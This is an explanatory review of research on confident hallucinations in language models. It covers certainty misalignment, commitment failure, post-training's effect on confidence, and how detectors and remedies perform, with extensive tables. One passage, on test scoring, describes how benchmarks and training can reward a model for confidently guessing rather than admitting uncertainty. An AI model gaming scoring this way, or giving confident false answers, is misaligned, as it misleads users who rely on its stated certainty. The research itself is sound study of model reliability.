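| 0.5 | 40% | 5% | 40 + 50 = 90 | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 15% | 15 + 150 = 165 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

The rule sets the certainty threshold at 0.5 when it uses all the answers, and 40% of the errors then count as certain. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the share of errors that count as certain falls to 15%. Correct answers are so common in the full set that the rule mostly avoids classifying them as uncertain, which keeps the threshold low.

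Simhi and colleagues saw the same effect in their early results. They used equal numbers because they wanted to show that certainty misalignments exist, and a low threshold would have made these errors look more common. The stricter threshold also labels more correct answers as uncertain.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors despite knowledge (HK+) counted as certainty misalignments, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. The rest were hesitations. The table gives the certainty misalignment share for three of the six models, with TriviaQA first and Natural Questions second. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests.

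| Measure | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% / 39.6% | 22.4% / 28.7% | 24.8% / 28.7% |
| Probability gap | 18.1% / 42.1% | 21.8% / 27.2% | 22.9% / 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% / 20.0% | 22.8% / 31.2% | 20.7% / 24.0% |

Switching from the probability gap to semantic entropy cuts the share from 42% to 20% for the basic Mistral model on Natural Questions, but raises it slightly for the instruction-tuned version. In a check on the Mistral models, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 produced more high-certainty errors, as expected when the samples vary less.

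These shares therefore depend heavily on how the researchers measured certainty. With almost any threshold, some errors would count as certain, because the certainty scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Simhi and colleagues found such errors across a range of thresholds, so the evidence that they exist is much stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

The shares also cover only errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. By the earlier estimate, those are about 10% of Llama's errors on TriviaQA, so certainty misalignments would be roughly 1% to 4% of all its errors on that dataset. The 10% estimate uses the strict six-out-of-six test of knowledge, and a looser test could give a much higher figure.

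### What the reader can see

A reader usually sees only one reply and not the model's probabilities. That reply may include a hedge, a refusal, or a stated confidence such as "80%".

This visible doubt can be less or greater than the model's internal uncertainty. The hesitating model in the first section split 45% to 40% between Sydney and Canberra, but the user read only "Sydney". Another model might answer "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" in all ten samples. The reader would see doubt, but the semantic entropy would be 0 because every sample names the same city. Ten refusals would also score 0, since they all mean the same thing. A researcher who measures only entropy could therefore mistake a consistent refusal for a confident answer.

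Whether a model expresses doubt also depends on whether the prompt invites it. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction permitting "I don't know", the same models' confabulation share fell from 36% to 4% and their expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So when a model is told to give only an answer, the lack of a hedge is weak evidence that it is certain. But the shift doesn't show that the models were internally uncertain about all those questions, because the labels don't measure internal certainty and one "I don't know" among 40 or more replies is enough to change a label.

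The figures also can't show whether the invitation makes the model refuse questions it would otherwise answer correctly, because they cover only questions the model had already got wrong. Measuring this would require giving the same invitation on questions the model normally gets right and counting the new refusals.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in closed models

Expressed uncertainty is easier to study in closed models, because researchers need only the replies. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models this way in August 2026. They wrote 3,000 questions that a model should usually decline to answer, with 750 of each kind:

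- **Fabricated entities:** people, organisations, places, concepts and works that don't exist.
- **Later events:** things that happened after the model's training data ended.
- **Obscure facts:** true, sourced facts that few texts mention.
- **Redacted documents:** questions about a supplied document with the answer removed.

Each model answered every question once at a temperature of 0, without search, tools or step-by-step reasoning. A second prompt then asked for its confidence from 0 to 100. A rule-based program labelled each reply as an abstention, a hedge, an unhedged correct answer or an unhedged wrong answer. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) combines three scores:

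EHQ₁ = share of abstentions and hedges

EHQ₂ = 1 − share of unhedged wrong answers

EHQ₃ = 1 − expected calibration error of the unhedged answers

EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃

To get the calibration error, the researchers sort answers into ten bands of stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share that is correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on each of 100 answers and 30 are correct, the gap is 0.6 and EHQ₃ is 0.4. Şenol and colleagues chose the weights in the last formula because they judged that an unhedged falsehood does the most harm.

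Overall scores ran from 0.31 to 0.81, with four Claude models in the top four places. The percentages below follow from the published scores of seven closed models:

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unhedged and wrong | Unhedged and correct | EHQ₃ | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 16.0% | 10.3% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 49.7% | 12.7% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
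| Nova Pro | 44.3% | 48.6% | 7.1% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 63.1% | 8.9% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 54.4% | 9.0% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 65.3% | 7.2% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Declining to answer and stating accurate confidence are different skills. GPT-5.4-mini rarely declined, yet its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely than any other model's except Claude 5 Sonnet's. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most often, but when it did answer, its stated confidence was a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

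When Şenol and colleagues restored the missing text in 259 redacted documents, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4-mini got all of them right. An inability to read therefore doesn't by itself explain the low scores. Restraint also varied with the kind of question. Nova Pro, for example, ranked tenth on fabricated entities and first on redacted documents.

The broad ranking is more reliable than the absolute percentages. Two people independently labelled a sample of 560 replies and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91), but the program's labels matched the final human labels much less closely (0.41). In that sample, the program overstated unhedged wrong answers by about 15 percentage points. It also undercounted restraint, but less for the Claude models than for the others, which exaggerated the Claude models' lead. They still took the top four places under the human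 labels.

The researchers chose questions that models were unlikely to be able to answer, so the 63% for GPT-5.4-mini isn't an error rate for everyday use. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first two scores. The panel also leaves out some newer systems, because GPT-5.5 didn't return replies reliably enough and two Gemini models couldn't run with reasoning switched off.

Stated confidence was hard to interpret when a model declined to answer. Models were supposed to report 0 in that case, but they did so in only 7% to 80% of abstentions, depending on the model. Claude 5 Sonnet often reported 95% to 98% instead, plausibly because it was confident in its decision to decline. Şenol and colleagues therefore left the confidence reported with abstentions out of EHQ₃.

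All these figures describe only expressed uncertainty. If GPT-5.4-mini invents a founder for an institute that doesn't exist, its internal probability for that name could be 95% or 40%, and you can't tell which from a single reply. Repeated sampling could help, even without access to the model's probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues did this with discrete semantic entropy to check 150 claims in biographies that GPT-4 had written. Applying the same method to the unhedged wrong answers in the 2026 study would show how many of them stay the same from one sample to the next.

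## Why models make confident errors about things they know

Certainty misalignments are a small share of a model's mistakes, and researchers have not settled what causes them. One possibility is that the right answer has a good share of the probability when the model begins to answer, but the model picks a single wrong token instead. Another is that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes the model more certain of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The evidence for post-training is better, but neither explanation accounts for why a harmless change to the prompt can make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a question it knows the answer to.

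### How common they are

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) first described these errors under the name CHOKE ("Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence"). It used two prompts to elicit them, the Alice-Bob story and a child's request for help with a school project. In between 10% and 40% of the errors despite knowledge (HK+), the model's certainty was above the paper's threshold. The follow-up study, which introduced the name certainty misalignment, used 56 prompts and found the range of 9% to 43% given earlier.

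Combining two sets of results from Simhi and colleagues turns these percentages into rough counts for Mistral-7B, with certainty measured by the probability of the first token:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model knows | 15,493 | 7,108 |
| Known questions it gets wrong under realistic prompts | 4.9%, or about 765 | 9.2%, or about 650 |
| Certainty misalignments among those errors | 17.6%, or about 135 | 39.6%, or about 260 |
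| Questions the model doesn't know | 7,650 | 14,689 |

The model makes a certainty misalignment error on about one in 115 of the TriviaQA questions it knows the answer to, and one in 28 of those from Natural Questions. If its answers to all the questions it doesn't know were also wrong, these errors would make up less than 2% of its mistakes on either dataset.

The counts are rough because the certainty percentages come from a separate, larger collection of questions. For that collection, the researchers allowed answers of ten tokens instead of five and discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to be sure that the rest were really wrong. If the models' certainty differed between the discarded errors and the rest, the counts would change.

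Simhi and colleagues report no certainty figures for errors from missing knowledge (HK−), so we can't tell from their results how many of the 7,650 unknown TriviaQA questions get a confident wrong answer. Even 5% would be about 380 errors, nearly three times the number of certainty misalignments.

### Whether they are more than noise

Simhi and colleagues argue that certainty misalignments are more than the few wrong answers that ordinary variation would put above any threshold, because the same questions keep producing them under different prompts. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the certain errors under two prompts. To estimate how much overlap to expect if certainty made no difference, they ran a permutation test, drawing 10,000 pairs of random subsets of the same size from all the HK+ errors under those prompts and measuring the overlap of each pair.

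On Natural Questions, the certain errors overlapped by 26% to 41% on average, depending on the model, and the random subsets by 5% to 14%. With semantic entropy as the measure, the certain errors overlapped by 13% to 27% and the random subsets by 4% to 10%. The gap remained when the researchers kept only the questions the model got wrong under both prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was then 47% for certain errors and 7% for random subsets.

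This rules out pure chance, but another comparison in the appendices makes the result less striking. Simhi and colleagues also measured how much the *least* certain errors overlapped, using groups of the same size. The table uses the child and Alice-Bob prompts, and its random figures come from the 2025 CHOKE paper.

| Model and question set | Random errors | Least certain errors | Most certain errors |
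|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 3.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 4.4% | 17.7% | 21.2% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 5.1% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.5% |

The least certain errors also overlap far more than random ones. In these four rows, their extra overlap is 60% to 79% of that of the most certain errors. A simple explanation is that a model's certainty about a question, whether high or low, carries over from one prompt to the next. Almost any group of errors chosen by certainty would then pass the permutation test. The result shows that high certainty in a wrong answer is fairly stable, but it's weak evidence that certainty misalignments are a separate kind of error with their own cause.

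Errors described as "fairly stable" can still change with the prompt. If two prompts each produce 100 certain errors and the index is 28%, they share about 44. On the other 56 questions, the model gives a right answer or a less certain wrong one when the prompt changes.

### When the right answer has probability but loses

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked at the probabilities at the moment a model begins its answer. A right answer can often begin in several ways, so they added up the probability of all of them:

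P_mass(c) = Σ P(v | Q), summed over every token v in S_c

Q is the question, c is the right answer, and S_c is the set of tokens that can begin an accepted wording of c. The researchers built S_c from each dataset's accepted answers, plus variants with different capitalization and spacing. Because the measure requires the right answer as an input, it can be used to study errors but not to detect them while a model is in use.

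In the paper's main example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin this answer include "Saint" (probability 0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), and the total probability of all such tokens, P_mass, is 0.501. But the most likely single token is "Mos", at 0.312. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it picks "Mos" and the model gives a wrong answer.

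Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned models on 3,000 short questions each, and the share of errors that met this definition rose with size:

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
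| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

The last column counts only errors in which the model's first token could not begin the right answer, as with "Mos". In the other 80% or so of commitment failures, the first token could have begun the right answer, but the model went wrong later.

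Sharing a first token with the right answer is poor evidence that the right answer was among the model's candidates. Suppose the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". P_mass counts all the probability on "Adam" towards Smith, although the model may have been heading for "Levine" from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that P_mass can't distinguish these cases.

Some of these cases may not be errors. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 83% of the answers that went wrong after the first token also matched an accepted answer on the second token. That is about 500 answers, or 30% of everything marked wrong. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" given for George Washington, which is odd because the scoring appears to accept any reply that contains an accepted answer. A correct answer whose wording is missing from the list of accepted answers would also fall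 into this group. Reading a sample of the group would show how common such answers are.

The strict cases are therefore the safer evidence, and they make up 3% to 10% of errors. The St Basil's example is unusual even among these. Its wrong token has 0.62 times the total probability of the right answer, so adding up the spellings would have given the right result. But in 16 of the 18 models tested, counting base versions, the median ratio in strict cases is above 1, which means the wrong token is typically more probable than all the right answer's spellings combined.

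In the largest instruction-tuned models, the ratio is 1.45 for Llama and 1.65 for Qwen, and nearly all of the right answer's probability is on one spelling. Grouping the spellings before choosing corrected only about 2% of the strict cases in those two models, compared with 6% to 7% in the base versions, which have had no instruction tuning.

According to the paper's summary, failures differ from correct answers in how the right answer's probability is spread, not in whether it is there. The paper's figures for Qwen3.5-9B don't fit this well, because the model gave the right answer much less probability when it failed. The most likely right-answer token averaged 0.26 in the strict failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. P_mass averaged about 0.26 and 0.79, so spelling made almost no difference.

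Most strict commitment failures look more like hesitation than certainty misalignment. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, a wrong first token can have at most 0.8, and the averages for the two largest instruction-tuned models were 0.49 and 0.57. Some of these errors would count as certain under the 0.5 threshold that the CHOKE paper gives for Mistral-7B on one prompt, but none could reach 0.95. A first-token probability of 0.2 is also much weaker evidence that a model knows the answer than six right answers out of six.

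Yeom and colleagues tried to extend the account to full-sentence answers, but their results conflict. In the main text, they report that wrong answers had an average P_mass of 0.77 at the point where the answer appeared, but in an appendix they describe the same quantity as close to zero throughout.

Still, as models get larger, the right answer is more often in contention when they fail, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that larger models store many facts they can't recall. This happens even without instruction tuning, as the two largest base models had commitment-failure rates of 40% and 42%. Instruction tuning does seem to affect how much probability the wrong token gets. In the strict cases, the wrong token's average probability stayed near 0.3 in base models of every size, but in the instruction-tuned versions it rose with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to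 0.49 for Llama.

### What post-training does to certainty

Simhi and colleagues found a similar shift among errors that models made despite knowing the correct answer. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

Instruction tuning doesn't always raise the share of errors labelled as certainty misalignments. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the share fell from 39.6% to 28.7%. This is probably because Simhi and colleagues set a separate certainty threshold for each model, which goes up if training makes all the answers more certain. A fixed threshold shows the change more clearly.

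Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used a fixed cutoff of 0.95. They gave 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, to five base models and their post-trained versions. Their measure of certainty is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

p̄ = exp( (1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ) )

T is the number of tokens, and p(yₜ) is the probability of the t-th token given the question and the text before it. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94 scores 0.96, so it counts as confident.

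| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, while confident correct answers increased by much less. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show the share of confident answers that were wrong, which is more useful for deciding whether to trust a confident answer. At the same cutoff, that share rose from at most one in 25 to between one in ten and one in four.

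This measure can hide a doubtful token among easy ones. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.7 and the next nine have 0.99 each, the score is 0.956. Longer answers therefore reach the cutoff more easily, and part of the increase could come from post-trained models writing longer answers.

Changing the prompt format also makes a large difference. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Huang and colleagues removed this format and gave three of the models the same plain prompts as their base versions:

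| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

With the same plain prompt, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the changed weights have an effect. But only 51% of the increase appeared with that prompt for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. For Qwen and Llama, most of the increase appeared only with the chat format. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' claim that the weights account for most of the increase.

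The counts for Qwen3-8B also differ between the two tables, at 50 and 1,768 in the first but 92 and 924 in the second. The direction of the effect is the same everywhere, but relying on any particular multiple would be unwise.

Post-training also seems to make the errors harder to catch by asking again. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, at a temperature of 0.7. In the post-trained models, 68.4% of the errors repeated with the same wrong name. It is unclear whether the name had to appear in all ten answers, because elsewhere they describe such errors as confirmed in at least five.

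As a result, semantic entropy did badly on the post-trained models. Its AUROC was 0.78 on the base models but 0.51 on the post-trained ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The second figure is far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues averaged over their own set of open models. The choice of questions could explain part of the gap. If the test included only confident errors, semantic entropy would have had little variation to detect, because models mostly repeat those errors across samples.

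### How training might create the certainty

Part of post-training often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and trains it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Huang and colleagues point out that the DPO formula never treats the gap between the two replies as large enough:

Loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

Pressure to widen the gap = βσ(−βΔ)

Δ is how much more the model favours the preferred reply than it did before this training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The pressure falls from 0.5β when Δ is zero to about 0.018β when βΔ reaches 4, but it never reaches zero. If the pair concerns a fact the model doesn't know, training can still reduce the loss by making the model surer of one reply, without teaching it the fact in a way that helps elsewhere.

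An experiment with Mistral-7B partly supports this. As the researchers repeated DPO on the same data, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight. When they limited the gap, there were 1,559 after eight passes. The two runs differed only in this limit, so widening gaps seem to cause confident errors when training goes on long enough.

After a single pass, though, the limit made a difference of only 39 errors, and the model had started with 1,615. Most of its confident errors predated the experiment. Extra DPO also did little to widen the gap in Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest multiple in the main comparison. Unlimited gaps therefore can't fully explain the jump between base and post-trained models.

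Test scoring is another possible cause. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.6 points, so declining would score higher.

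This explains why a model answers instead of declining, which is a matter of expressed uncertainty. Taken one step further, it could also explain internal certainty. Suppose a model has three candidate answers with a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being right, and each correct answer earns one point. If the model samples the answers in those proportions, it averages 0.34 points. If it always gives the first, it averages 0.40. Training that rewards points would therefore push the first answer's probability towards 100%, although it is still right only 40% of the time. Whether this happens in practice depends on how developers score answers during training, rather than how they test finished models.

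The same pressure would apply when a model hesitates. A model that splits 45% to 40% between Sydney and Canberra could become almost certain of Sydney if training rewarded the leading answer often enough on similar questions. The hesitation would then become a certainty misalignment, because the correct answer, Canberra, would still be in the weights. This is plausible, but none of these studies followed individual questions through training to see whether it happens.

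They also don't explain the role of the prompt. Llama answered "polar bear" under one prompt and "Arctic fox" under another with the same weights, so post-training alone can't have determined the answer. Measuring P_mass for the same question under both prompts would show whether the right answer lost probability or kept it while a wrong answer became more likely.

### Confident errors without knowledge

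An uninformed guess (HK−, HC+) is easier to explain, because the model doesn't know a right answer that the error must override. False training text can cause this kind of error. If most of a model's training text about a subject repeats the same mistake, the model predicts that text accurately by giving the mistake high probability. This can happen in a base model with no post-training.

A model can also become certain of a name it has little reason to prefer. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors on PopQA were most frequent for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, well below the most popular ones. Base models gave low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar subjects, which was a sign of ignorance. Post-training apparently removed this sign, since post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability above 0.95.

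These errors may not all come from missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can fail on a rare fact that it has stored, and Huang and colleagues didn't test for knowledge by asking the questions in other ways.

Huang and colleagues looked for the right answer inside Mistral-7B with the logit lens, a method that converts the model's state at each layer into token probabilities. When the model was confidently wrong, the right token ranked below 50th in over 35% of cases, too low for the right answer to have been a close runner-up. The right token ranked first in fewer than 5% of cases, but this figure is less informative because a wrong answer can only have the right token in first place if both answers begin the same way.

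The two studies mostly look at different errors, so this result does not necessarily contradict the commitment-failure account, in which the right answer keeps a good share of the probability. Yeom and colleagues selected errors where the model put a probability of at least 0.2 on the right answer's first tokens. When a wrong answer's first token has a probability of 0.95, only 0.05 is left for all other tokens.

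A low rank doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, either, because in a certainty misalignment the right answer could rank just as low under the prompt that causes the error and still rank first under another. The logit lens also showed no early difference between confident right answers and confident wrong ones. In both, the leading token was barely ahead until about the last 15% of the layers, where its lead grew to more than 4 logits, making it over 50 times as probable as the runner-up.

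## Which detectors and remedies work on which type

Detectors that look for uncertainty catch hesitations but miss certainty misalignments, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer shows little uncertainty. Probes and tests that alter the question seem to do better on these errors, at least in the short factual tasks tested so far. How well a remedy works depends more on the model's knowledge than on its certainty. Existing methods correct a fair share of the errors a model makes about things it knows. When the model lacks the knowledge, only methods that bring in outside information help much, and even those correct about 20% of the errors they detect.

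### Certainty scores and self-reflection

Simhi and colleagues tested two methods that withhold an answer when the model's certainty is low. One uses predictive entropy, which averages how improbable the model's own sampled answers are:

PE ≈ −(1/L) Σ log p(lᵢ)

L is the number of samples and p(lᵢ) is the probability of the i-th sample. The other method counts how many samples differ from each other.

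Both methods can catch the error when a model gives Sydney 45% and Canberra 40%, but not when it gives Sydney 95%. They miss the 95% error whether it is a certainty misalignment, where the model's weights contain the correct answer, Canberra, or an uninformed guess, where they don't.

This weakness is clear on questions that a model has the knowledge to answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on ScientistQA, whose questions list facts about a scientist and ask which of two candidates fits. They separately checked which questions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew the relevant facts for. On those questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing and close to its score on post-trained models in the previous section. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement between repeated samples, reached 0.59. On TriviaQA, the two detectors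 scored 0.71 and 0.75.

Simhi and colleagues tried a self-reflection prompt, which asks the model to reconsider its answer. They also tried null-shot prompting, which had improved accuracy in earlier work and tells the model to consult a section of examples that doesn't exist. Such prompts can help only if the model changes its answer, and a model that is certain of its error will probably repeat it.

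### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, using answers that researchers have marked right or wrong. It doesn't depend on what the model writes or how probable the words are. Simhi and colleagues took the activations from the 15th layer at the last token of the answer.

They also tested whether a probe trained under one kind of prompt works under another. For each of the four kinds (truthful, persona, Alice-Bob and realistic), they used up to 1,000 errors despite knowledge (HK+) and 1,000 right answers, and kept 30% for testing. A probe trained on one kind lost less than 5% in performance on another. The errors overlap only partly between kinds of prompt, so the probe can't simply have memorised difficult questions.

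Simhi and colleagues take this as a sign that HK+ errors share a mechanism across prompts. But the test changed only the wording around the question, not the model or the source of the questions. A probe could pass it and still fail on legal questions or long answers. Changing the model already makes detection worse, since a probe trained on a general dataset was worse at catching a model's errors than one trained on that model's own errors.

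Other results for this family are less encouraging. The three detectors that Tong and colleagues trained on internal signals scored only 0.57 to 0.73 on the ScientistQA questions whose facts Llama knew, though they scored 0.73 to 0.87 on TriviaQA. Probes also need access to activations, which users of closed models don't have.

### CM-Score

Certainty misalignments are rare enough that a method can miss most of them and still have a good average. Simhi and colleagues therefore introduced the CM-Score, the share of these errors that a method mitigates:

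CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|

C is the set of certainty misalignments, and M is the set of errors that the method mitigates. In the strict version, C includes only errors that are certain on all three certainty measures, while in the flexible version it includes errors that are certain on at least one. Suppose 20 errors are certain on all three measures and 60 on at least one. A method that mitigates 5 of the 20 and 30 of the 60 scores 0.25 on the strict version and 0.50 on the flexible one.

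The certainty methods and probes can only flag an answer so that the system withholds it; they can't produce a better one. Simhi and colleagues still count a withheld error as mitigated, because the user no longer receives a confident falsehood. But a system that refused every question would then score a perfect 1, so the CM-Score is meaningful only alongside the share of right answers that a method leaves alone, which they also report. Abstaining is also a rather poor outcome for this type of error, since the model could have given the right answer.

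On Natural Questions, prompting had the lowest CM-Scores, followed by certainty methods and then ordinary probes. A probe trained on examples that were 65% certainty misalignments scored highest, beating the existing methods by 1% to 5%. Certainty methods did well on errors in general but much worse on certainty misalignments, while ordinary probes did only slightly worse on certainty misalignments than on errors in general.

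The low score for certainty methods is almost inevitable, because the researchers chose these errors for the model's certainty and then tested methods that act only when the model is uncertain. Predictive entropy and semantic entropy are also closely related, so an error with low semantic entropy will usually have low predictive entropy too. The result for probes is more informative, because the selection did not require the activations to differ between certain errors and right answers.

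The figures for prompting come only from the instruction-tuned models, since base models don't reliably follow such prompts. The other averages cover all six models, so comparing them with the prompting figures is partly a comparison between different sets of models.

Steering can replace an error with the right answer, but the published rates imply that applying it to Llama on 1,000 TriviaQA questions the model has the knowledge to answer would correct about 8 errors and spoil about 29 right answers.

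### Perturbing the question

Tong and colleagues built another kind of detector, which removes part of the question and checks how the model's preference changes. In their example, the prompt asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called All-Stars. The correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton played with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. They suggest that the model links "Warner Bros. Records" more strongly with Clapton, although both men are associated with the label.

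The detector measures how much the model prefers its chosen answer to the alternative:

m(x) = ℓ(chosen | x) − ℓ(alternative | x)

Here x is the prompt and ℓ is the log-probability of an answer, adjusted for its length. The method then has two stages:

1. It neutralises one keyword at a time, by replacing the numbers that represent the keyword with an average, and records how m changes.
2. It removes an influential keyword from the prompt and repeats the first stage on the keywords that remain.

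A classifier uses the results of both stages to predict whether the original answer was right.

The first stage isn't enough by itself, because right answers also depend heavily on single keywords. Neutralising a keyword changed the preference by 0.50 on average when the answer was right and 0.45 when it was wrong. Right and wrong answers should differ in the second stage. If the model wrongly chose Clapton, removing "Warner Bros. Records" makes the preference depend mainly on the All-Stars clue, so it moves to Stewart. If the model rightly chose Stewart, removing the All-Stars clue leaves a record label that fits both men, so the model has no strong preference.

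This works only if the model knows the facts. If it doesn't know who played with the All-Stars, removing the misleading clue won't uncover the right answer. The AUROC on ScientistQA is consistent with this: it was 0.91 on questions whose facts the model knew and 0.79 on the full set. A detector trained only on questions about scientists reached 0.93 on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

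Tong and colleagues also tested whether repetition in training creates these keyword links. They trained models further on text about invented people, repeating one shared fact more often for one person than for the other. The models' preferences moved towards the person more often paired with the fact, strongly in Ministral-3 and only slightly in Llama-3.2. Repetition could be one cause of HK+ errors, but it doesn't obviously explain the Arctic fox error, since the instruction that triggered it contained nothing about animals or Greenland.

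Ordinary use is harder than ScientistQA, where each question comes with two candidate answers, one of them right. An open question comes without an alternative answer, so one has to be supplied. Tong and colleagues had a language model write it in two of the other benchmarks. If the alternative is also wrong, a shift towards it reveals much less. The full method also requires many runs of the model per question, although first choosing the keywords by attention or gradients reduced the computation with almost no loss of accuracy.

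### Comparing the answer with outside evidence

A detector that checks an answer against a reliable text doesn't depend on how certain the model was. In principle it can catch all four types, including the uninformed guess, where the samples show no uncertainty and the weights don't contain the right answer. It misses errors that the text doesn't cover.

The accuracy of MiniCheck, a program that scores how well a text supports a claim, depends heavily on the evidence it is given. Tong and colleagues gave it full profiles of the scientists in ScientistQA, and the version that compared both candidates reached an AUROC of 0.99. The same version scored 0.82 on TriviaQA, where it had no such profiles. On two benchmarks that require calculation, it did no better than guessing.

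Outside knowledge can also serve as a remedy, but a limited one. Kim and colleagues found that methods that use it corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, meaning unhedged errors that no rewording or change of settings had fixed. The other methods they tested corrected almost none.

The 20% figure averages three quite different methods, so it doesn't measure how often a model succeeds when given the right document. One method gives a small model evidence written by a larger model, and another comes from research on editing facts in the weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that a method's success depends on whether it supplies the missing fact. When another team restored the missing passages in the redacted documents described earlier, the models answered 99% of the questions correctly, so finding the right text is probably harder than using it.

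### Fourteen methods on two models

These correction rates come from a re-evaluation of 14 published methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Kim and colleagues first sorted the models' errors with the re-elicitation test, then ran each method on the original questions. The table averages the results for the methods that use some form of uncertainty. "Corrected" is a share of the errors a method detected, not of all errors.

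| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, if labelling included an "I don't know" prompt | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, if labelling included that prompt | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Kim and colleagues regard the high score for expressed uncertainty as a failure because they don't count an admission of doubt as a hallucination. That seems too harsh. They label questions, not replies, so the original reply may still have been an unhedged falsehood, which a detector should flag.

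Under the basic labels, the uncertainty-based methods missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. A gap appeared only when the labelling included the prompt that allows "I don't know". The few remaining confabulations were questions the model got wrong every time without ever admitting doubt, and the methods missed half of them. One would expect this if the remaining errors were mostly uninformed guesses, although Kim and colleagues didn't measure internal certainty.

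Results also varied widely between methods. The 50.4% average has a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some methods missed few of these errors and others missed nearly all of them.

Kim and colleagues also grouped the methods by where they measure uncertainty. Methods that use the model's words were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that compare several samples corrected the most semantic illusions. Methods that use internal states were best at detecting confabulations, which is consistent with the argument for probes. But each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group, so a single strong method could account for a group's lead.

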